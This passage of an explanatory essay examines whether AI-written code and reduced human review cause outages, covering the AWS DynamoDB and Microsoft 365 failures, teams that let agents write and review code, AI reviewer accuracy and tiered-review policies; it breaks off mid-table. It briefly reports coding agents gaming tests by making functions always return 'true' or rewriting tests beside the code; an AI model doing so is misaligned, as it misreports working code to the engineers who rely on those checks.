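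The closest later policy statement concerns how Amazon measures engineers. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published a memo that called counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures because they are disconnected from what matters. The memo described long-term outcomes as better measures, but said they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. According to the memo, the counts will probably keep tracking useful results for some time.

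Amazon partly fits the last step of the feared sequence, because a failure made managers strengthen human review, at least for a while. But the public evidence doesn't show that an earlier cut in review caused the failure, or that managers came to believe it had.

### A race nobody had seen

Large outages also happen without any reported link to AI. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an AWS database service that many other services depend on, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. The effects lasted about fourteen and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected services.

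AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an unusually detailed post-mortem, traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for directing traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the service keeps working if one or two fail.

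Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor passed this check and was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first Enactor didn't repeat the check, so it then replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left DynamoDB with an empty address record. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

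Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. A reviewer might have asked what would happen if a long time passed between the check and the update, a question like the one about the shop's retries, where the danger also came from an unusual delay. But checking a plan's age, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are each sensible. If different people had added them in different pull requests, each change might have looked fine. Code review works best on faults inside one change, and this fault came from how several parts worked together.

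Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records in a little over two and a half hours. The rest of the outage came from systems that relied on DynamoDB. The software that manages AWS's rented servers had such a backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. A reviewer who caught the race condition would have prevented the whole outage, but better recovery software could have prevented much of the damage even if nobody had found it.

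PC Gamer ruled out AI coding tools as the cause of this outage because it was a DNS error, but the type of error doesn't show who wrote the faulty code. AWS called the defect latent and did not say in its post-mortem who introduced it, when, or whether anybody reviewed it. The code may well be older than coding agents. It is safest to say only that nobody has attributed the outage to AI.

### A fix that waited until November

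Microsoft's outage of November 2026 shows how long a change can appear safe. In July, Microsoft began rolling out a fix for the gateway servers that connect users to its Microsoft 365 services. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for the platform, said the update went through the company's safe-deployment process and ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*.

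The fix contained a defect that Lamanna called "lock contention". A lock lets only one processor core at a time use a piece of shared data, while the others wait. With more cores, more can end up waiting, so the newest and most powerful servers were the most vulnerable. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores and missed the problem.

On 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from its chat service, Teams, to the gateway that also handled its email service. An unrelated issue had already taken nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service. Lamanna said the move was routine and that the missing capacity would have been harmless by itself. When American usage reached its daily peak, the combination triggered the defect.

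The gateway's normal protection then made things worse. When a server stops responding, Microsoft automatically sends its users to healthy ones. If 14 of 100 servers are out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more load than usual. If ten more fail, the remaining 76 each carry about 32% more than usual, which makes them more likely to fail too. Rediff's *Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026), citing Lamanna's account, reported that over 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have kept the failure in one part of the gateway.

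Email was down worldwide for almost 24 hours, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained*, and British hospitals cancelled some operations. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* explains that the fix took longer because the July code was too old for the usual rollback procedure. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install the fix and restart them again.

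A measure of quality based on quick reverts would have counted the July fix as a success, and so would a study that followed each change for 30 or even 90 days. Anyone who read the code in July and worried about the lock would have had to justify that worry despite three months without an incident.

Microsoft said early on that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Gulf News reported that no AI agents were involved. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* said the final post-incident report ruled out the use of AI tools. These statements might mean that no agent took a harmful action on the day of the outage, or that no AI tool helped to write the July fix. The second would be a much stronger claim, and Microsoft would have to know how somebody had written a change four months earlier.

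### What a post-mortem can establish

Investigators can usually find a check that would have stopped the failure. Microsoft could have run a load test on newer machines, and AWS could have checked the age of a plan a second time. Amazon's shopping site already had an approval process that would have stopped its failure, but somebody skipped it. The skipped approval is the most informative of the three because it shows that people weren't following the company's own rules, while the missing load test shows only that Microsoft hadn't anticipated one combination of conditions.

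After almost any failure, somebody can name a check that would have caught it. But a company can't afford to run all of the thousands of checks it can think of. To conclude that skipping one was a mistake, we would need to know what the check would have cost and how many other faults it would have caught. A post-mortem examines a single failure, so it rarely includes either figure.

Post-mortems also tend to recommend technical fixes. AWS disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could correct the race condition, and planned new tests for recovering its server-management software. Microsoft planned to divide its gateway into smaller zones and to stop redirected traffic from causing a cascade, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled*. These fixes would help whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code, and whether or not anyone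 had read it. That may be why companies can learn a lot from an outage without finding out whether they have cut review too far.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a reviewer would have caught a fault. The race condition in DynamoDB looks obvious in a summary of only the three steps that collided. Any original reviewers would have seen those steps among many lines of ordinary code, without knowing that one of them was dangerous.

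### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether AI or missing review causes failures, a company would need to connect four kinds of record:

- For each change, which parts an AI tool wrote, which tool it was, what instruction the engineer gave, and what people altered afterwards.
- Who reviewed the change, whether they commented, and whether software approved it automatically.
- Which change or changes introduced the fault behind each incident, including faults that engineers patched without a revert.
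- The same information about authorship and review for changes that caused no incident.

Companies are most likely to neglect the last of these, but a list of incidents means little without it. Suppose a company merges 20,000 changes in a year, half of them written by AI, and has 34 incidents.

| Who wrote the change | Human review | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
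| AI | Yes | 4,000 | 4 | 1 |
| AI | No | 6,000 | 18 | 3 |
| A person | Yes | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| A person | No | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

In this invented company, AI-written changes caused 22 of the incidents and people's changes caused 12. AI-written changes are no more dangerous than people's when both get the same review, but they cause more incidents because they more often go unreviewed. A manager who saw only the totals might restrict the AI tools. With different numbers in the table, the same totals could arise because AI wrote worse code and review made no difference. The surveys of whether companies have had an AI-related outage can't distinguish between these cases.

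Even the full table could make review look less useful than it was if the company sent its most dangerous changes to reviewers, because those changes would be more likely to cause incidents. Assigning reviewers to changes at random would remove this bias. But large outages are so rare that the company would have to count smaller incidents and faults caught just before release, which may have different causes from the outages it fears most.

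A company could run a blind test to learn whether a reviewer would have caught the fault that caused an outage. It would mix the faulty change with harmless ones and give them to engineers who know the system but don't know what caused the outage. The engineers would get as much time as reviewers normally have. If three in ten found the fault, one reviewer would have had about a 30% chance of preventing the outage, and two independent reviewers about 51%. The harmless changes would show how often the engineers raised false alarms. People may read more carefully in a test than in normal work, so the detection rate would probably be an upper limit.

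Outsiders have almost none of these records. AWS commits to publishing a post-mortem only when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers, so an incident like Kiro's would not normally qualify. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists both press reports that blame Kiro and Amazon's denial. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon told The Register it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. Amazon released no data that others could use to check this.

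## Can automated review replace human readers?

Some teams have already stopped paying people to read code. A blind test, in which reviewers look for a known fault among harmless changes, would work as well on an AI model as on engineers. If the model found more faults than the engineers and cost less, a company would need some other reason to keep paying people to read code.

### The argument for dropping human review

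Supporters of automated review argue that it can improve on the human review companies actually get without matching the most careful colleague. Only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sampled at Microsoft dealt with defects. At the firm with the doubling target, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment even before agents wrote most of the code. Beck adds that pull requests often sat for days, and that by the time somebody noticed a structural problem, the team had built three more features on top of it.

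Human reviewers also can't keep up as the volume of code grows. At the pace of Fagan's inspections, 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to read a million lines. Agents can now write that much in days. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with AI, argues that when agents speed up coding, the bottleneck moves to planning, review, testing and deployment, which still run at human speed. A company must then let the review queue grow or accept code with less review.

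Automated review can cover every line of every change for less than human review costs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review and an average time of about 20 minutes. At that price, the hypothetical company that paid people $100 for each of 10,000 reviews would pay $150,000 to $250,000 a year instead of $1 million. But at the firm with the doubling target, the average developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, and reviewing them all would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer. The firm spent $856 per developer on Claude Code that month, so thorough automated review could roughly double that bill.

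The most ambitious teams have agents run the program and check what it does, instead of relying on reading the code. Busy human reviewers rarely have time to do this.

### Teams that have stopped reading code

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the technology chief of the software company StrongDM sets rules for its AI team that people must not write or review the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who saw the team's work, calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption.

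McCarthy's team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by making a function always return "true", and it could rewrite a test stored beside the code. The team therefore writes "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. An AI model judges what share of the program's runs would probably satisfy the user. The team built clones of outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

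This is a serious attempt to replace reading with evidence, but the same misunderstanding could enter the process at several points. Suppose an agent at the online shop wrongly assumes that the payment provider discards duplicate requests. If an agent making the same assumption builds the clone of the provider, the clone will discard duplicates too, and the double charge will never appear in tests against it. A score based on the share of satisfied users can also hide a rare fault. If the provider's reply gets lost once in 1,000 payments, the score could be 99.9% even though every customer with a lost reply pays twice.

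Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that existing legal frameworks "assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work", whereas nobody at StrongDM reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the clones by hand.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team of three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, that built an internal product in five months without typing any code. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until they all approved it. Agents often merged the result themselves.

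At Fagan's pace, three engineers could have read about a third of that code in five months of full-time reading. They spent their time on the agents' working environment instead. They had Codex write software that enforces rules about which parts of the program can depend on which. They also enabled Codex to start the product, click through it and record videos of a bug before and after the repair. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

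Lopopolo acknowledges that the agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and that for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up after them. Scheduled agents now do much of this work. He also says that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly, and that nobody knows how the design of such a program will hold up over years. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product, so a failure would have done far less harm than one at a bank. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a reason to publish a success.

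Boris Cherny of Anthropic described a fourth step, beyond the one where he placed the company in July 2026. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Claude would start most of the agents itself at this step, with hundreds or thousands running at once, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny said that Anthropic was pushing towards this. Yet Anthropic says that its AI reviewer runs on nearly every pull request but doesn't approve any, because approval is "still a human call". The two statements are compatible if people keep approving code that they mostly don't read.

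### What an AI reviewer sees and returns

An AI reviewer starts from the diff, a list of the lines a change adds and removes. It may also get the surrounding code, the request behind the change and the team's rules. It returns a summary and comments on particular lines.

In Anthropic's tool, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Agents then check each suspected bug, remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. Larger changes get more agents. An engineer who receives a comment can fix the code, reply, mark the comment as incorrect or ignore it.

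A reviewer can find faults only in what it can see. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it runs effectively doesn't exist for it. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Anthropic's tool found an older bug in neighbouring code that kept wiping stored encryption keys. A reviewer with only the diff would have missed it. But searching all the code doesn't help with facts recorded elsewhere, such as the terms of the shop's contract with its payment provider.

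### What the reviewers catch, miss and wrongly flag

According to Anthropic's own figures, its tool reported problems in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each. For pull requests with under 50 changed lines, the share was 31%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool stopped a one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

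These figures don't show how many faults the tool missed. A tool that finds 7.5 faults out of eight gets the same score as one that finds 7.5 out of 75. The 1% figure may also understate how often the tool is wrong, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, or may not know it is wrong if they haven't read the code. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it isn't evidence that people read more.

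In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) collects much more mixed reports from users. Some teams say that AI reviewers catch over 95% of bugs in some cases, while some developers dismiss the comments as "text noise". He recommends treating AI reviewers like spellcheckers and keeping a person responsible for approval. His figures are second-hand, and users can't count bugs that nobody found.

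Independent researchers have found that AI models tend to report faults in correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models both correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its written requirements. More elaborate instructions could make this tendency worse. The models could also give persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts.

Because most changes are sound, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 37 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault, close to the rate at which agents' code in open-source projects needed repair. An automated reviewer that finds 30 of the 37 and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes raises 78 alarms, of which 48 are false. Engineers who see this many false alarms may start dismissing the real ones. If the reviewer wrongly flags only 1% of sound changes, about a quarter of its alarms are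 false.

When an agent handles the review comments, a false alarm can lead it to break correct code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges an AI reviewer by whether the final program works, counting both the faults the reviewer repairs and the ones it introduces. By this measure, a helpful reviewer can become harmful as the code it reviews improves. Suppose a reviewer repairs half of all faulty programs and breaks 5% of correct ones. If 800 of 1,000 first drafts are correct, review raises that number to 860, but if 950 are correct, review lowers it to about 927. Running tests after each revision would catch some of this damage.

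### GitHub's AI reviewer and time to merge

The best field evidence on an AI reviewer concerns how it changes people's work, not how many faults it finds. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. The study compared 689 maintainers of open-source Python projects who adopted the tool with 1,902 who did not, before and after each adoption.

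The tool seems to have increased the maintainers' work. After adopting it, they reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, though some of those comments may have been Copilot's own. People submitted many more changes in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but their submissions then fell below the comparison group's. Submissions from bot accounts kept rising. People's changes also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines.

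Copilot's review was associated with faster merging for pull requests submitted by people and slower merging for those submitted by bots. At any given moment, a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than a pull request it had not reviewed, while a bot's was about 21% less likely. The comparison group included both people's and bots' pull requests, so the second figure may partly reflect how long bots' pull requests wait regardless of Copilot's review. Someone also has to turn on Copilot's review, and the changes they turn it on for may differ from the rest.

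Xu and colleagues treat successful and faster merging as a sign of efficiency and, more tentatively, of quality. But time to merge doesn't measure correctness. A reviewer that approved the shop's double charge in a minute would look more efficient than one that spent an hour finding it. The study also provides little evidence about coding agents, because most of its bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a library. Agents ran only 13 of the 119 bot accounts and submitted 1.7% of all pull requests. Some agents' work may also have been submitted through people's accounts, which Xu and colleagues counted as human.

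### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

If an AI author and an AI reviewer tend to miss the same faults, the second check adds less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss exactly the same faults, because the second check then catches nothing new.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each check misses a share *p* of the faults, both miss *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). For two checks that each miss 10%, this gives:

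| Correlation between the misses | Faults that both checks miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the model writing the code and the model reviewing it come from the same family, the errors they miss will be highly correlated, because the models share training data, design and training goals. It adds that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. The degree of correlation is still a hypothesis. Models from the same family can still miss different errors, because their answers vary between runs and a model asked to look for faults works differently from one asked to finish a feature.

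Adding copies of the same AI reviewer helps only with faults it misses by chance. Suppose a model always misses 5% of faults and misses about another 5% at random on each reading. One reviewer misses about 10%, two together miss 5.3%, and ten still miss 5%. A person who missed half of all faults would catch slightly more of the remaining faults than a second AI reviewer, if the person's misses were independent of the model's.

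People can lose that independence if they read the AI's report first. Maintainers can judge a change from Copilot Reviewer's short report, but those who do will probably overlook whatever it leaves out. A shared source of information, such as Amazon's outdated wiki page, has the same effect.

To measure the overlap, researchers need faults they already know about. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 30 documents generated by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted faults. The study was designed to compare reviews by the same model with reviews by models from Google and OpenAI. The records of the same-model reviews are weaker. They lack the model's raw output, and in several of those runs, all 30 files have the same time stamp.

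Reviewers' scores on planted faults could also be too optimistic. Planted faults differ from those the author model makes because it misunderstood the task. A second copy of the model might easily spot a planted fault but miss one that comes from a misunderstanding it shares.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* avoids this by having Claude and Codex review each other's code, so the mistakes are the models' own. But the tasks are competitive programming problems, which state exactly what a correct program must do. Neither design measures how often AI authors and reviewers share mistakes in a company's ordinary code, where the request may be vague and omit many of the relevant facts.

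### Porting Bun in 11 days

Conditions for automated checking were close to ideal in May 2026, when the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year to translate it by hand.

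He wanted to switch because Zig leaves programmers to decide when to free memory, and their mistakes kept making Bun crash or leak memory. In the safe part of Rust, the compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, which are individual checks of a result. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. Willison considers this crucial to the project, because the tests could define what the new version had to do.

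Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner compares this to separating human authors from reviewers, since authors want their work merged. The separation may help a model for a simpler reason, because a reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning is less likely to repeat it.

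The reviewers caught serious faults. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to a library that would close it a moment later, then freed the block immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code looked plausible, and the Rust compiler accepted it. This is good evidence that one copy of a model can find another copy's mistakes, so their errors don't overlap completely. Sumner presents this bug as one of many the reviewers caught, but a list of caught bugs can't show how many they missed.

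Two AI reviewers had checked every line by the time the first full translation was complete, and Sumner writes that "Absolutely none of it worked yet". He had told the agents not to compile anything at that stage, so this is weaker evidence against AI review than it seems. But it shows how much the project depended on the next stage, when agents fixed the errors the compiler reported and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a recurring problem, he usually changed the agents' process instead of correcting the code by hand.

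The tests also did not fully define correct behaviour. Sumner lists more than a dozen crashes, leaks and similar bugs that his team had to fix in a recent Zig release of Bun. Bun's developers were already running the test suite on every commit with a tool that detects memory errors, and feeding Bun random inputs around the clock, so the bugs had presumably got past much of this testing. A faithful translation can also carry over mistakes in the old program's logic. Sumner planned to wait until after the next release to reduce the use of Rust's unsafe features, where the compiler checks less.

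His account appeared about eight weeks after the 11 days ended, and Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran for longer than that before it caused an outage. Judging the port fairly would require comparing the number of crashes and wrong results that users report over a year or so with the same count for the Zig version. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so outside counts would be more convincing than its own.

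The port also made Bun's developers dependent on a tool they might not always have. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, US export controls had made Fable, the model behind the port, unavailable. If a team doesn't know its own code and needs one particular model to understand or repair it, the team might have to wait until that model is available again.

### Which systems have an answer to check against?

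Bun's advantage was that somebody had already decided what the program should do and had written most of it down in a form that a machine could check. Many other translations between programming languages share this advantage, as do attempts to make an existing program faster, where a team can run the old and new versions and compare their results. Compilers, file formats and network protocols often have published standards with tests. In this kind of work, human readers may catch few ordinary defects that automated checks miss, especially if the agents can't alter the tests.

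Even a detailed standard covers only what its writers thought of. Microsoft ran load tests on its gateway fix, but mostly on weaker machines than the ones that later failed. Security is particularly hard to test against a standard, because attackers look for behaviour that nobody listed.

Automated review of a payment system has only a partial standard to check the code against. The rule "Never charge a customer twice for the same order" is easy to state and test once somebody has thought of it. An experienced engineer could have added it before the shop merged its change, while almost anyone could have added it after a wave of complaints. A company that replaces human reviewers with tests therefore still needs people who can tell which rules are missing.

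Automated review has the least to check against when a product is new. No test can settle in advance whether customers want a feature, or whether today's design will make it expensive to add a second currency in two years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's experiment, argues that automatic rules can capture some of what experienced developers know, but "they can only go so far". It recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most rather than trying to eliminate the need for it.

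Bun's developers will face this problem too. The old tests can show whether a new feature breaks something that used to work, but the Zig version can't serve as a reference for how the new feature should behave.

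## How can an organisation review less and still judge its risks?

When no test can show whether a change is right, somebody has to judge it, but few companies can pay people to read everything their agents write. They can still choose which changes people read, reserve time for reading them, check whether anyone understands the resulting code, and let somebody outside the project stop a release. Each of these measures costs money or causes delay, so a company under pressure may keep them in its policy after they have stopped working.

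### Choosing what goes unread

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes the usual case for risk-tiered review, which is that a documentation change needs far less checking than a risky one. A risky change may need security checks, tests written by people, approval from the code's owner and a trial release.

Meta has put this into practice with RADAR, a system that merges changes it rates as safe and sends the rest to people (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). In a year, the average change at Meta roughly doubled in size and each developer submitted 51% more changes, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. RADAR has examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

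Most changes from agents must pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the American law on financial reporting), and code from any automated source that Meta has not vetted. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher that every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as the removal of unused code. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can still reject them. Code submitted by people faces a stricter limit by default, and only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualifies.

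Changes that RADAR had examined were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. These figures don't show that dropping human review was safe, because RADAR handles changes that already looked safe. A fairer comparison would be with equally low-risk changes that people had read. Adams and colleagues add in a footnote that experts went through the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This evidence is more relevant, although the experts presumably knew what had gone wrong and worked for Meta.

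Even a good risk score can miss many of the changes that cause incidents. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's model with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But if people reviewed only the flagged changes, nobody would review the other 40% of those that cause incidents.

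Each organisation within Meta can set its own threshold. One organisation has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. Meta also relaxed a threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. Adams and colleagues say that this did not make the system less safe, but they give incident and revert rates only for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after. Relaxing a rule gradually can be sensible, as it was when airlines extended their maintenance intervals. But a team with a long review queue has a strong reason to loosen its threshold and little reason to tighten it again.

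### How a dangerous change passes as harmless

RADAR's AI reviewer treats better error handling and new tests as signs of safety. The online shop's change had both, since it retried payments after a time-out and came with a test. Meta's exclusion of financial code might have stopped it, but a shop that copied the safe categories without the exclusions could merge the change without anyone reading it, and customers could be charged twice. A rule that protected only the "payments" folder would also miss the change if the retry code were in a general networking library.

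RADAR's safe categories also include restructuring that is meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but many reviewers distrust such changes when AI wrote them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries whether they would accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. 52.3% were likely to accept such restructuring from a person, but only 19.7% were likely to accept it from AI. This was the largest drop among the eight types of change surveyed.

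The survey probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship, because it always asked about people's code first and its question about AI-written code put more emphasis on explanation. The reviewers' suspicion also doesn't show that these changes are faulty. But an agent can wrongly describe a change as restructuring, so it makes sense to put such a change in a low tier only after a check has confirmed that the program still behaves the same way.

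A good record can also mislead. RADAR merges changes made under one of Meta's standard sets of instructions for agents only after those instructions have gone 60 days without an incident. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran for longer than that, more than three months, before it failed. The number of changes matters as much as the number of days, and Meta sets a minimum for both. After 100 changes without an incident, the true incident rate could still be nearly 3%.

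### A policy for a payments system

Suppose that a payments company merges 10,000 changes a year and that each human review costs $100. It could divide the changes like this:

| Tier | Which changes | What they need | Changes a year | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Anything that affects whether, when or how often money moves; permissions; deletion of data; the tier rules themselves | Two reviewers, one of whom knows the payment provider, then release to 1% of customers first | 1,000 | 2,000 |
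| Medium | Other changes to what customers or staff can do | One substantive review | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Low | Documentation, wording, and restructuring that a tool has shown to be equivalent | Automated checks; afterwards, a person reads a random 5% | 6,000 | 300 |

The company would pay $530,000 for 5,300 reviews, instead of $1 million to review every change once. The most dangerous changes would get two reviewers, as changes to critical systems did during Amazon's reset. The payment retry would be in the high tier wherever its code was stored, because it affects how often the company asks for money.

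The random sample tests whether the rules put changes in the right tiers. If 1% of the changes in the low tier belonged in a higher one, that would be 60 changes a year. The sample would include about three of them, with a 95% chance of at least one. Finding three would leave the other 57 in the wrong tier, but engineers could see what the rules had missed and search for similar changes.

Engineers who deal with payment failures should write the definitions, because they know which harmless-looking code changes have caused trouble before. Somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on output should approve any changes to the rules. Any engineer could move a single code change up a tier, but moving a whole category down would require evidence from the sample.

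Under cost pressure, organisations would probably cut the sample first, because no release waits for it and 297 of the 300 reviews would find nothing wrong with the tier. Teams might also split a risky change into parts that each qualify for a lower tier. Even if teams applied the policy honestly, it would have trouble catching a fault like the one in Amazon's DynamoDB, which arose from several reasonable-looking steps that worked badly together.

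### Protecting the time to read

A policy that requires 5,300 reviews works only if people have time to do them. He and colleagues recommend planning for review as carefully as for writing code, and setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside the output target. They also want companies to monitor which code people no longer review.

By their figures, to keep substantive reviews at 39% of pull requests as volume tripled, people at the firm that doubled its output would have had to do almost twice as many as they did by the end. With the reviews they did, the firm could have stayed at 39% only if volume had grown to no more than about 1.7 times its starting level. A depth target therefore makes a company choose between paying for more review and accepting less output. This makes it useful, but it's also why managers with an output target may resist it.

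Reviewers can easily meet both kinds of target without reading the code. Approvals without comments count towards coverage, and a reviewer could satisfy a depth target by typing "looks good". A company could measure review better by occasionally putting a known fault into the review queue, counting how many reviewers find it, and removing it before the merge. This takes reviewers' time and may annoy them, but a manager can't improve the result by asking for more comments.

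Better tools can help reviewers do more in the same hours. Appajodu and Boyapati explain that Prizm, the review tool at Salesforce, groups the files in a large pull request by purpose, so a reviewer can see a server change next to the page that depends on it. It also shows earlier defects, the original request and the reason it flagged a particular line. The full analysis can take up to five minutes, so it runs in the background.

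They report no figures on whether reviewers who use Prizm find more faults. If Prizm does save time, managers could have reviewers read more closely or give each reviewer more pull requests. The second choice would leave reviews as shallow as before.

### What reviewers ask for before they start

Companies can also reduce the cost of review by having authors do more of the preparation. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass before they began, and 57% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose. About 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who or what had written the code.

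Respondents most often put off reviewing a pull request because it had a vague, generic AI-written description (65%). About half put off very large changes that nobody had split up, and the same share put off behaviour changes without tests. One respondent described a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Many respondents proposed requiring different evidence for different types of change. Before altering a database, for example, an author might have to show a trial run and a plan for undoing the change. The shop could require every change to payment requests to include a test of a lost reply, which its payment retry lacked. Other respondents wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person could have open, or to send risky changes to the people who know the affected part of the system.

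Such rules take some of the author's time, which may be less than the time they save the reviewer. But the survey recorded what people said they do and want, and did not measure whether projects with such rules have fewer defects. Many of the people invited to take part worked on open-source projects, whose maintainers can usually leave a stranger's pull request waiting. An employee may find it hard to do that to a colleague whose manager counts merges.

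An agent can also write a convincing description, a set of tests and a statement that somebody will maintain the code. The respondents seemed aware that these have become easy to produce. When they judged newcomers' AI-written work, 82% gave a lot of weight to professional responses to feedback, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. For the same reason, a company might learn more from a short conversation than from another required field in a form.

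### Asking people to explain their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose turning that conversation into a formal check, called a comprehension audit, for leading AI laboratories. Independent auditors choose a piece of work that may include many pull requests, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.

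The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No single person has to know everything, but each important part needs someone who understood it when the team approved the work. Contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

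The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors verify the fix. The pause continues during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining individuals, because people who fear for their jobs are more likely to hide what they don't know.

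The laboratory doesn't have to audit everything. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 25% and 17 audits, the chance of missing every failure is 0.75 multiplied by itself 17 times, or a little under 1%. Rarer failures need more audits:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
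|---|---|---|
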